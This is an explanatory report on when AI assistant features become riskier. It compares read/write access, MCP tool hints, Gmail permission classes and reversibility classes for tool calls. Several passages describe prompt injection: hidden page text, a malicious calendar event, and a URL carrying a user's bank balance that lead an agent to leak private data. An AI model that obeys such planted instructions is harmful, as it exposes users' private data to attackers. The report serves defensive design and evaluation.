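# Irreversible and Consequential Actions as a Test of When an AI Assistant Feature Becomes Riskier

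## How AI assistants came to act, and what developers publish about it

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is software that uses a language model to respond to requests in ordinary language. Early versions could only answer, but current ones can also send email, book tables, buy goods, delete files and change settings in other companies' systems. A user can ignore a bad answer, but has to return a bad purchase for a refund and usually can't take back an email sent to the wrong person.

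Developers and regulators need some way to tell when a new ability has made an assistant riskier. One candidate is to ask whether anyone can undo the actions the ability allows, and how much harm those actions could do if they were wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI applied a version of this criterion to Operator, an agent (an assistant that carries out a task through a series of steps) that works in a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company sorted tasks and actions by how severe the possible harm was and how easily a bad outcome could be reversed.

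### The parts of an acting assistant

An assistant feature is a capability that a developer adds to an assistant product, such as a browser, a link to the user's calendar, or a purchase function. Developers often add features without releasing a new model.

Most features work through tool calls. A language model only produces text, so the developer gives it a list of outside programs and a format for requesting them. When a task needs one, the model writes a request such as "read this file" or "send this email to this address". Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes either another request or an answer for the user. A task can take dozens of calls. In Operator, the requests are mouse clicks and keystrokes, and the result is a new screenshot of the page.

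A connector is a ready-made link between the assistant and an account the user holds elsewhere, such as Gmail or Google Drive. Once the user signs in and approves a set of permissions, the assistant can call any tool the link offers. OpenAI has called its connectors "apps" since December 17, 2025, according to Drio's *What Are ChatGPT Apps?*, a vendor's guide that takes the date from OpenAI's help pages. Businesses can also connect their own systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format in which an outside server lists the tools it makes available. Some of those tools can write and modify data as well as read it, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*.

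Prompt injection is text that an outsider plants in a web page, email or file to make an assistant that reads it follow the outsider's instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the example of a prompt in a web page's invisible elements, which could lead an agent to pass private data from a connector to the attacker.

A system card is a developer's published report on the risks, tests and safeguards of a model or product. The name is an industry convention. Cards have no fixed contents and run from a few pages to book length.

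### "Find me running shoes"

Suppose a user types those four words into an assistant that can only search. The assistant fetches pages from several retailers, compares prices and reviews, and writes a short list with links. The retailers' servers log its visits, but the assistant has read-only access, which means it may retrieve information but not intentionally change the system that holds it. If the assistant misjudges what the user likes, the result is a poor list.

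An assistant that controls a browser can go further. It can open a product page, pick a size and add the shoes to the basket. The retailer's system then holds a new record, possibly tied to the user's account. Because this step changes something outside the conversation, the assistant needs write access, which is permission to change an outside system by creating, sending, editing, buying or deleting. The change has very little consequence, since the user can empty the basket with a click or forget about it.

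An assistant that can also pay completes the checkout. The user's address and card details go to the retailer, a bank authorises the payment, and a warehouse receives the order. By this point several companies' systems have changed, and closing the chat window won't reverse those changes. If the size is wrong, the user has to send the shoes back and wait for a refund, perhaps minus postage. The user also may not have wanted the purchase at all, since "find" is not obviously a request to buy.

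OpenAI considered nearly the same case for Operator, in which the assistant searches for shoes, proceeds to the retailer's checkout page and completes the purchase. The company identified completing the purchase as the risky action that called for a safeguard. The assistant already changes something outside the conversation when it adds the shoes to the basket, but payment is the first such change that OpenAI thought worth interrupting a user for.

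### OpenAI's products, from reading to acting

OpenAI's own releases did not follow the order of the shoe example. The acting product came first, by ten days.

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. It viewed web pages through screenshots and typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser, so it could fill in forms or order groceries on sites that had no special integration with it. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented this as turning AI "from a passive tool to an active participant".

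Deep research followed on February 2. Given a question, it spends between 5 and 30 minutes reading online sources, sometimes hundreds of them, and returns a report with citations. OpenAI suggested it for scientists and policy analysts, and also for people choosing a car or a refrigerator, a use similar to that of the assistant that only searches for shoes. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) contrasts it with Operator, which it says "can take real-world action".

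On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged the two into ChatGPT agent and added a terminal (a text window for running commands and code) and access to connectors. Operator had run on a separate site, so OpenAI could call this the first time users could ask ChatGPT itself to take actions on the web. The connectors let the agent see information, such as an inbox or a calendar, but to act on those services it had to ask the user to log in through the browser. The same assistant could have read-only access to a mailbox through a connector and write access through the browser.

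That division has since faded. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, connected apps can now create and update information where the outside service supports it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* (2026) covered the July 9, 2026 arrival of ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for long tasks. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users of the withdrawn 2025 product to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) lists agents that take on continuing responsibilities among the launches announced in late September.

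Using AI assistants to take actions is still uncommon in late 2026. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) put current use at 8% of American adults, based on a June survey of 7,675 people by a public relations firm that sells services in this market.

### Why a feature needs looking at apart from its model

Developers already test new models and publish reports on them, but these reports may not cover every change in an assistant's powers, because developers sometimes change those powers without training a new model. They also sometimes train a new model that leaves the assistant's powers unchanged.

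On March 11, 2025, OpenAI also released Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, through its API, which other companies use to build on its models. The model could now work outside a browser, on a developer's own machines, and the developer could rewrite its instructions. OpenAI added a section to the existing system card to address these changes, and warned of more mistakes in unfamiliar environments, abuse on a larger scale, and greater damage from a successful prompt injection, since the injected instructions might now reach a computer's operating system.

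Other changes have been quieter. OpenAI updated the Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps in ChatGPT to add write capabilities. Its forum post *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* advised workplace administrators to review the apps' permissions and reauthorise them where needed. On August 25, 2026, ChatGPT Work became able to complete tasks on some websites that require a login, which OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* alongside a change to scheduled tasks. OpenAI also once reported on its status page that a fault had switched off write actions for some workplace connectors, and told administrators that they could turn them on again manually in the settings. Whether the assistant could edit a customer's files through those connectors therefore depended on a setting, regardless of what the model was capable of.

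A feature can also keep its name while the models behind it change. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an independent catalogue of agents, lists several models that users could choose from, including GPT-5.1, and notes that older ones are removed over time. The system card in the entry dates from the July 2025 launch, when OpenAI described the agent as a model in the same family as o3.

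Safety documents mostly focus on the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is a typical example, but more useful here than most because it also covers a product. After the introduction, it reports many tests that OpenAI also applies to models that only converse. These cover refusals of hateful or illicit requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), factual accuracy, image inputs, performance across languages, and social bias. The card then discusses risks specific to the product, including prompt injection, mistakes, and harmful tasks, before turning to outside testing and the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scheme for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI tied its assessment of Operator, an agent built on GPT-4o, even more closely to the model, carrying over two of the agent's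 four framework ratings, for persuasion and cybersecurity, from GPT-4o.

This arrangement is reasonable because many dangers do come from the model, and a developer that tests it once can reuse the results in every product built on it. But adding a purchase function to a product may greatly increase the harm from a planted instruction, even though it won't change the model's record on hateful requests. OpenAI made this point about ChatGPT agent, where it expected prompt injections to do more damage than in earlier launches because the agent had more tools available at once. The chance that a prompt injection succeeds depends partly on the model, but the harm it can then do depends on what the product lets the model do.

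Developers also publish documents that are not about a particular model. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) explains how apps connect to ChatGPT, how users and administrators authenticate them, and which controls apply, and it includes a section on write capabilities. Its purpose is to describe the controls, not to report how often they fail.

### Asking the user and informing the public

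People who propose to grade features by the reversibility and consequence of their actions can have either of two decisions in mind.

The criterion applies to two decisions. The first is whether the assistant, while working on a task, must stop and get the user's approval before it takes an action. This stopping point is called a confirmation gate. The second is whether the developer must publish something before releasing a feature. A rule that determines which changes require a new or updated safety document is called a documentation trigger.

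ChatGPT's permission settings are an example of the run-time use. The options that OpenAI lists for connected apps include always asking, allowing read actions, allowing low-risk actions and, for some apps or accounts, allowing everything. The read option is based on whether an action needs write access, while the low-risk option is based on a judgement about harm. OpenAI explains that the setting only changes when ChatGPT asks before using access that the app already has. A cautious user and a careless one can therefore have the same feature with the same powers, and a developer deciding whether to publish a safety document about that feature has to consider both.

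The two decisions also rest on different information. When an assistant is about to send an email, the software can check who will receive it and what is attached. A developer preparing to release an email feature knows only the range of things people might do with it. Mistakes in the two decisions have different consequences too. An unnecessary confirmation wastes a few seconds, though users who see too many may stop reading them, and a missing one can let a wrong payment through. An unnecessary safety document takes up staff time and may delay a launch, but if a necessary one is missing, customers and outside researchers cannot tell what the developer tested.

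A criterion can therefore work for deciding at release which features need a document, yet work poorly as a run-time rule for when the assistant should ask the user, or the reverse. Write access is fairly easy to check at release, because the permissions a feature requests usually show whether it can change anything. As a run-time rule, it would make the assistant ask before adding any item to a basket or saving any draft. Irreversibility works better at run time than at release. Software can often make a fair guess about a single action, since a message to the user's own address matters less than one to four hundred customers. But an email feature can send both, as can most of its competitors, so the test does little to identify which of those features needs a document.

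The two uses can also lead to different conclusions because of scale. Suppose a shopping feature buys the wrong size once in every thousand orders. For any one customer, that is a nuisance but hardly a reason to add another pop-up. At a million orders a week, it means a thousand wrong parcels, and outsiders might reasonably want the developer to publish the error rate.

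## Read-only and write access: where the line runs

To sort features by write access before launch, a developer needs a test that gives the same answer no matter who applies it. One workable test classifies a tool call as a write if it is meant to change the state of a system outside the conversation, and as a read otherwise. A feature that can make even one write call has write access.

The word "succeeds" matters because access depends on what a feature can do. A feature that attempts a payment has write access even if the payment fails because the card has expired, and nothing changes. "Outside the conversation" excludes the answer on the user's screen and the model's working notes. "Intentionally" excludes the log entries that almost any server makes when someone contacts it. Intention here means the purpose someone built the tool for, whatever the model or the user had in mind, so a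 tool for deleting files performs a write even when the model calls it by mistake.

### The web's older version

Web engineers have drawn nearly the same line since the 1990s. Every request a browser sends over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, starts with a method that names the kind of request. GET fetches a page. POST hands the server data to process, such as a completed form. PUT replaces the content at an address, and DELETE removes it. Of these four, only GET is safe under the HTTP standard, which defines safe methods as those whose "defined semantics are essentially read-only", meaning that the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server.

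The label lets a search engine's crawler follow every GET link it finds, and a browser load pages in advance, with no expectation that this will buy or delete anything. The standard also advises browsers to distinguish safe from unsafe methods when they present possible actions, so that the user knows about an unsafe one beforehand. An earlier version from 1997, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods*, gives a reason that fits AI assistants rather well: "the software represents the user in their interactions over the Internet".

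Safe requests may still have side effects. The standard's examples include a log entry, even one that fills the disk and crashes the server, and a click on an advertisement that charges the advertiser's account. The client isn't accountable for these effects because it didn't ask for them. A site owner who creates a link ending in "page?do=delete" must make sure that a GET request can't trigger the deletion. Otherwise, a crawler that was only checking links could wipe the site. A client that treats GET as read-only is therefore trusting the server's builders to have followed this rule.

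HTTP methods also used to leave some reads without a label. Long searches don't fit well into a web address, so many sites accept them by POST, and an observer who doesn't know the site can't tell such a search from a purchase. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new, safe method that carries the search terms in the request body. Until sites adopt it, a developer who looks for write access by counting POST requests will class some reads as writes. This is less serious than classing a write as a read, since it only leads someone to take a second look at a harmless feature.

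### Four hints for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) draws the line between read-only and write access tool by tool. Since March 2025, the server that offers a tool has been able to attach four true-or-false hints, called annotations, to the tool's description. The assistant or other application that calls the tool (the client) can use these hints to decide how to treat it. The definitions and defaults below come from the MCP specification, and the example uses come from an account that MCP's maintainers published in March 2026.

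| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not only additions | true | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the results for untrusted content |

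The second and third hints apply only to tools that write. The defaults are cautious, so if a server's author leaves all four hints blank, a client should assume that the tool writes, may destroy things, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

readOnlyHint is the closest of the four to HTTP's safe methods. destructiveHint is easy to misread, because its opposite is "additive", not "harmless". Sending an email adds a message and paying a bill adds a transaction, so an honest developer could arguably mark both tools as non-destructive. A client that warned only about destructive tools would then give no warning about either. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of tool approval, avoids this problem by counting a tool as destructive if it can send messages, move money, run arbitrary commands, or irreversibly delete or overwrite data. An idempotent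 tool can also do harm. Deleting a file is idempotent because repeating it has no further effect, but the first deletion still removes the file.

The maintainers call all four "hints" because the client can't verify them. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. They settled on a compromise in which clients must treat hints as untrusted by default, but each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. A company can reasonably act on hints from servers it runs itself, while someone who installs a stranger's server can't. Most clients, however, treat any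 installed server as trusted.

According to the maintainers, hints are most often used to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. They can also feed a policy engine, a program that applies rules such as "no destructive tools without approval" and can check the hints against other information. Hints can't make a model resist prompt injection, and they don't enforce anything. To guarantee that a tool won't leak data, a developer has to restrict its network access or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions.

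A hint on one tool also can't describe the danger of combining several tools. The maintainers point to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls one piece of content in such a session can get the model to read private data and send it out. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. A tool that searches a user's email has the same hints in every session, even though it may be harmless in one and dangerous in another.

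Adoption is patchy, in part because developers and businesses want different things. Developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while businesses want more hints than exist. No client lets users filter tools by their hints. The code-hosting company GitHub offers the closest equivalent, a read-only mode in its server that about 17% of the server's users enable. That is a respectable share for an optional restriction, but it is unclear whether the other 83% rejected the mode or never noticed it.

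The share of tools that carry annotations depends on which tools researchers sample. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry and found that annotations were widely used but too coarse to show, for example, whether anyone could compensate for an effect afterwards.

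Accuracy is harder to measure. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compared tools' own hints with a registry of labels they had drafted and found differences for 118 of 481 tools. The labels may account for some of these differences, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved matched the registry.

Most clients ignore the hints. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source clients and toolkits handle an ordinary MCP tool call by default, and in 39 of them a destructive hint made no difference. Most of these never ask the user for approval, and most of the others ask with or without the hint. But Microsoft's code editor VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses the hints to decide whether to ask.

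The researchers also calculated what would happen if every client asked for approval before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of 25 applications. The share of pairs in which the tool could run without human approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But for tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which users would face a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The hints could be much more useful than they are now, but only if server authors fill them in.

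The four hints have not changed since the maintainers' account. The latest revision of the protocol, dated July 28, 2026, removes sessions and alters how servers ask users for information, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints. An interest group is considering six proposals for new annotations, up from five in March. According to the Model Context Protocol page on the group, it can recommend changes but not make them. Among other questions, the group has not settled whether a hint should be able to change between calls.

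### Five hard cases

Suppose a planted instruction makes an assistant fetch a web page whose address ends with the user's date of birth and bank balance. The request is an ordinary GET, and the only change it makes on the server is a log entry, which the definition excludes. But the attacker who owns the site can read the data in the log, and the user can't get it back.

The line fails here because it tracks changes to outside systems, while the harm comes from information reaching the wrong person. Counting any outgoing data as "sending" would leave almost no feature read-only, since every web search sends the user's words to another company. It is better to keep the definition and ask separately whether a feature can carry private data to outsiders. Moving the data from the address to the body of the request wouldn't help. As Reschke and colleagues point out, intermediaries are less likely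 to log the body, but the attacker still receives it.

The second case is a database query. In SQL, the language that most databases use, the SELECT command retrieves rows. But a SELECT query can also call a function, and a programmer may have written that function to delete old customer records. Such a call falls on the write side of the line, as it should, because it intentionally changes the database. Software that approves any query beginning with SELECT would wrongly treat it as a read. A more reliable check is to run the query in a read-only transaction, in which the database rejects changes to its tables. Similarly, if a site accepts SQL in requests that use the new QUERY method, the method's "safe" label is accurate only if the site refuses queries that write.

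Opening an email usually marks it as read, so a user who treats unread messages as a to-do list may miss something. But the assistant opened the message to retrieve its text, and the mark is a side effect, like a log entry. The word "intentionally" in the definition therefore puts the action on the read side. That seems right, because a stricter definition would count nearly all reading in a browser as writing. A tool whose purpose is to mark messages as read would still be a write tool, even though it leaves the mailbox in the same state. Opening an email can also load a remote image whose address identifies the recipient, which lets the sender know that someone has opened it. This is a small version of the first case, and the line misses it for the same reason.

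Saving a draft that nobody else sees is a write, because the email provider now stores a document that wasn't there before. Adding shoes to a shopping basket is a write too. The line between read-only and write access classifies both actions correctly, but it doesn't show how little they matter, so it is a poor measure of risk.

Gmail has a single permission, gmail.compose, for managing drafts and sending email, according to Google's current developer documentation. A developer who uses it to let an assistant save drafts also grants the power to send them. The developer can prevent this by giving the model no tool for sending, but then the limit depends on the developer's own software rather than on Gmail. It makes sense for a review before launch to record both the permission and the tools.

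Whether a tool that runs code has read-only or write access depends on where the code runs, since one line of a program can read a file and the next can delete it. In a sandbox with no network connection, no passwords and only copies of the user's files, a program can't change any outside system, so the feature has read-only access at most. With a network connection and the user's login details, the same tool can do almost anything the user can. The difficulty comes from bundling many possible actions into one tool, and the distinction works once the developer applies it to the environment instead of the tool's name. If nobody has established the limits of the environment, MCP's cautious defaults are a sensible starting point.

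### Why Gmail treats reading as the greater risk

Google reviews outside apps before they can use certain permissions for people's Gmail accounts, and it grades those permissions in three classes. "Non-sensitive" permissions require only basic verification, "sensitive" ones require more, and "restricted" ones require the most. An app that stores restricted data on its own servers, or transmits it, must also go through a security assessment. The current documentation puts permission to read email in a stricter class than permission to send it, the reverse of what grading by write access would produce.

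| Gmail permission | What an app can do with it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.labels | See and edit labels | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.send | Send email for the user | Sensitive |
| gmail.metadata | See headers and labels, but not the body of messages | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | See messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not permanently delete messages without using the trash | Restricted |
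| mail.google.com | Do all of the above and permanently delete messages at once | Restricted |

Permission to edit labels is in the lowest class, even though editing is a write, while permission to read only who wrote to whom, but not the messages, is in the highest. Google's *Restricted Scopes* similarly lists both full and read-only access to Drive, the company's file storage service, as restricted. Reversibility doesn't explain the classes any better, since permission to permanently erase a mailbox is in the same class as permission only to read it.

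Google's definitions suggest that the amount of data explains much of this. Restricted permissions give "wide access to Google user data", while sensitive ones give access to specific data. Permission to read a mailbox can expose years of letters, receipts and medical appointments, including messages from people who never agreed to share anything with the app, while permission to send exposes none of these. Google treats sending alone as the more limited option, and its *Restricted scope verification* advises developers whose apps only occasionally send email not to request full access to the user's messages.

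A platform might have other reasons to worry more about reading. Users usually find out when an app sends a message by mistake, because the recipient may reply or a copy may appear in the sent mail, but they may never know that an app has copied their mailbox. An app that can read mail could also get into the user's other accounts, because many services email a password reset link whenever someone requests one. An app that can only send mail could embarrass the user or defraud the user's contacts, but it couldn't read those links.

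In July 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that outside developers could access the contents of Gmail users' messages, and Google had to defend the practice, according to eWeek's *Criticism Prompts Google to Clarify Policies on Gmail Content Access* (2018). Later that year, Google announced that every app with restricted permissions would have to undergo a review from January 15, 2019. Apps that missed the deadline would lose their existing access after March 31, according to Google's *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*. Google has therefore used permissions for years to decide which apps need closer scrutiny, and its closest scrutiny doesn't match the division between read and write access.

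The grading may not apply unchanged to AI assistants. It suits cases where the main worry is a developer who misuses or loses people's data. An ordinary app sends the messages its programmers designed it to send, but an assistant's model chooses the words and sometimes the recipient, so send access carries its own risk. Read and send access are also riskier together, because an assistant with both can leak the mail it reads without needing another way to get the data out. If the inbox also contains messages from strangers, the assistant has all three parts of Willison's trifecta.

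### The case for the line, and against it

The best argument for using write access as a criterion is still that a reviewer can usually check it before launch. The answer is also hard to dispute, since even a product manager who argues that a purchase is low-risk has to concede that it is a purchase.

The outside system can often enforce the line between read-only and write access as well. If an assistant holds only gmail.readonly, Gmail will reject any attempt to send a message, even if a planted instruction led the model to try. Judgements about harm can't be enforced this way, because no email provider can block only the messages the user would regret.

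*How are AI agents used?* (2026) applied a similar distinction to about 177,000 MCP tools, using automated classification to sort them by whether they help an agent perceive, reason or act. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), which attributes that analysis to Stein, reports that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. This rise makes the line between read-only and write access more important, because assistants cross it more often, but it also means that write access no longer sets a feature apart from most others.

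The case against drawing the line at write access is that it leads to two kinds of error. The first is counting dangerous reads as safe, which leads to missed warnings. Gmail's classes and the web address with a bank balance in it both show that reads can be dangerous, and seeing a stranger's medical record can do more harm than editing most documents. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, a read/write rule missed 11 of 29 harmful actions. The second error is treating trivial writes as risky.

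A rule for safety documents could reduce the first error by also covering features that combine wide access to private data with any way of sending it out. The second error has no comparably simple fix, because saving a draft and emptying a bank account both count as write access.

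## Reversibility: what it takes to undo an action

Saving a draft differs from emptying a bank account because the user can delete the draft and be back where they started. Reversibility is meant to capture this difference, but it is harder to check than write access because a reviewer has to find out what would happen after a mistake.

### The definition from automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to work out which actions lead from a starting state to a goal. Planning researchers call an action reversible if later actions can restore the state that existed before it. This matters because an irreversible action can lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached.

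Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, give the definition for a simple planning language called STRIPS. A state is the set of facts that are currently true. An action a has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, a list of facts it deletes and a list of facts it adds. Taken in state s, it produces the state

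a[s] = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

An action a changes a state s into a new state, a[s], by removing some facts and adding others. The action is "uniformly reversible" over a set of states if the same sequence of later actions leads from a[s] back to s for every state s in the set.

Suppose an assistant has one tool that removes the star from a starred message and another that adds a star to any message, leaving it unchanged if it already has one. Adding a star always undoes a removal, but removing a star undoes the use of the other tool only if the message was unstarred beforehand. With a record of the earlier state, the assistant could still restore the message by either removing the star or doing nothing.

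Reversibility in this sense depends on the states under consideration and on the actions available. If a developer takes away the tool that adds stars, removing a star becomes irreversible for the assistant, even though the tool that removes stars works as before. Reversibility also depends on what counts as part of the state. If the state includes the fact that Dana has read the salary list, none of the assistant's tools can remove that fact.

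### Three conditions in practice

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration in their study of November 2026:

1. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

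An audit log may record exactly what a setting used to be without giving the assistant the ability to change it back. The log also doesn't undo the effects on anyone who relied on the wrong setting in the meantime.

Engineers have focused much of their effort on the first condition. They usually use snapshots, which are saved copies of a system's state that software can restore later. A snapshot can restore only what it contains. *Returning to Development States* (2026) reports a test in which researchers stopped a coding agent partway through a task involving both code and a database, then had a new agent finish it. The new agent failed all five attempts from a clean copy and all five from the code changes recorded by Git, a version-control program. It succeeded in four of five attempts from a full snapshot, which included the database. In the other snapshot attempt, the database was restored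 correctly, but the agent overlooked a remaining step and marked the task complete.

Undo features for coding agents have similar gaps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose undo log covers every file the agent creates, changes or deletes with its own tools. The log misses files that change as a side effect of a command, such as one that installs a software package. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working folder, apart from empty subfolders, most file permissions and some version history. It does not undo network requests or calls to outside services.

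Restoring a saved copy of the old state works better than rebuilding it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) studied agents that change their own instructions. When the researchers restored a saved copy of the old instructions, the agent's results matched the original's as closely as two runs of the original matched each other. When they regenerated the old instructions instead, agreement was about 16 percentage points lower. Neither method could take back answers the changed agent had already given users.

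Actions on remote services are harder to undo because the assistant's developer doesn't control those services. *Planarian* (2026) proposes snapshots that also cover the affected parts of a remote service, even if the service has no checkpoint function of its own. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo an outside effect such as a payment.

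### Restoring and compensating

An action can fail these conditions without being a disaster. A customer who sends back a pair of shoes and gets a refund, less postage, hasn't restored the earlier state, but most people would accept the result. Three terms separate the possibilities:

- A **reversible action** is one after which someone with the authority and means can fully restore the earlier state.
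- A **compensable action** is one that nobody can fully undo but whose effects someone can offset at a bounded cost.
- An **irreversible action** is one whose effects nobody can restore or adequately compensate.

Compensation has a long history in database research. A long-running transaction holds on to parts of the database and delays other work. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a series of smaller transactions so that other work can happen between them. The database system guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. An assistant could arrange a trip in the same way. If it books a flight and a hotel and then finds that the conference is full, it cancels the hotel and the flight and pays any fees.

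Sometimes only a trivial detail separates compensation from restoration. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and then removed it. If the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite kept an empty bookkeeping table that hadn't been there before. Because the database had not fully returned to its earlier state, the researchers count creating a table as compensable.

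Many remedies also expire. An undo window is the period when a remedy is available, such as the days before a hotel's free cancellation ends or before a trash folder empties itself. An email service can create a short window by holding each message for a few seconds, so the sender can cancel it before anyone receives it. Once a window closes, a reversible action may become irreversible without anyone doing anything else.

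An undo window doesn't help once someone has read a secret. Neither does a backup, because the user usually still has the information and has lost only its secrecy. Deleting a public post removes the text from the site, but not from readers' memories or screenshots. The user can sometimes make the disclosed information useless, for example by changing a leaked password, but this doesn't work for information that can't be changed, such as a medical history.

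### Five classes for tool calls

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes, each with a suggested policy for the assistant.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because no outside state changed | Act without asking |
| R1 | Restorable | The actor writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify the user |
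| R2 | Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the effect, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction | Never act autonomously |

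R3 is needed because the classes describe what the actor can recover, rather than what anyone can recover. If an assistant deletes a mailbox that only an administrator can restore, the deletion is reversible for the company but hard to recover for the assistant. A user can still explicitly authorise an R4 action.

An edit to a private file is R1 if the software first saved the old version and confirmed the save. In the researchers' file tests, an edit without a saved copy defaulted to R4, and the software withheld it. A refundable booking is R2 if someone knows the cancellation fee in advance. If getting the money back means arguing with the airline, R3 fits better. Permanent deletion is R4, or R3 if someone outside the assistant's control could still recover the data.

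A sent email is R4 under these rules, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because its purpose is to deliver content to someone else. If a change only triggers a notification, as when someone moves a meeting and the calendar alerts the guests, the class depends on whether the actor can undo the change itself. The researchers acknowledge that this convention is disputable, and that a reviewer who counts every notification may choose a higher class.

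*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) instead classifies a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Each classification suits some emails. A correction is enough to fix a wrong meeting time but does very little after the assistant has sent the payroll to a customer. A single label for the "send email" tool will therefore be too strict for the first message or too lenient for the second.

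The classifier can account for some of this variation. It looks up each tool in a registry and applies fixed rules to the details of the call, without using a language model. It assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise. The rules give consistent results, but their accuracy depends on the judgement of the people who wrote them.

### How well the labels hold up

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Waghmare and Sufi labeled the tools with help from AI, and their draft labels put 333 at R0, 31 at R1, 18 at R2, 39 at R3 and 115 at R4. By these labels, more than half of the tools that change anything are irreversible at their broadest, and fewer than one in six are restorable.

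MCP's own hints differed from the registry's labels for 118 of 481 tools. Some of these differences were unavoidable because the hints cannot express compensation, so they had to differ on every tool labelled R2. Under a rule that requires approval from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the labels would have changed the outcome for only 61 tools, adding an approval prompt for 41 and removing it for 20.

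The AI-assisted review is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because the reviewer was Sufi himself. For 139 of the 148 tools he rated, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for six.

The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the scale. Sufi kept 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. He moved 15 of the other R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might see a change and who can recover from it. The near-total disagreement over R1 is a problem because that class would let an assistant change things without asking.

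The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to count how often different rules would have paused the agent for approval. The runs came from two benchmarks. AgentDojo tests agents against planted instructions, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. All the runs used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attackers reached their goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the goal to a particular action in 29 of them.

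| Rule | Harmful actions paused, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask for every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard tracks what the agent has done so far. Once the agent has read data in a session, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. In this replay, the guard also counted web page visits as calls that could send data out, because a page's address can leak data.

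That choice accounts for the whole improvement over the read/write rule. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, the number of harmful actions paused fell from 29 to 18, the same number as under the read/write rule. The result supports watching for leaks through actions that look like reads, but it doesn't show that grading writes by reversibility catches more attacks.

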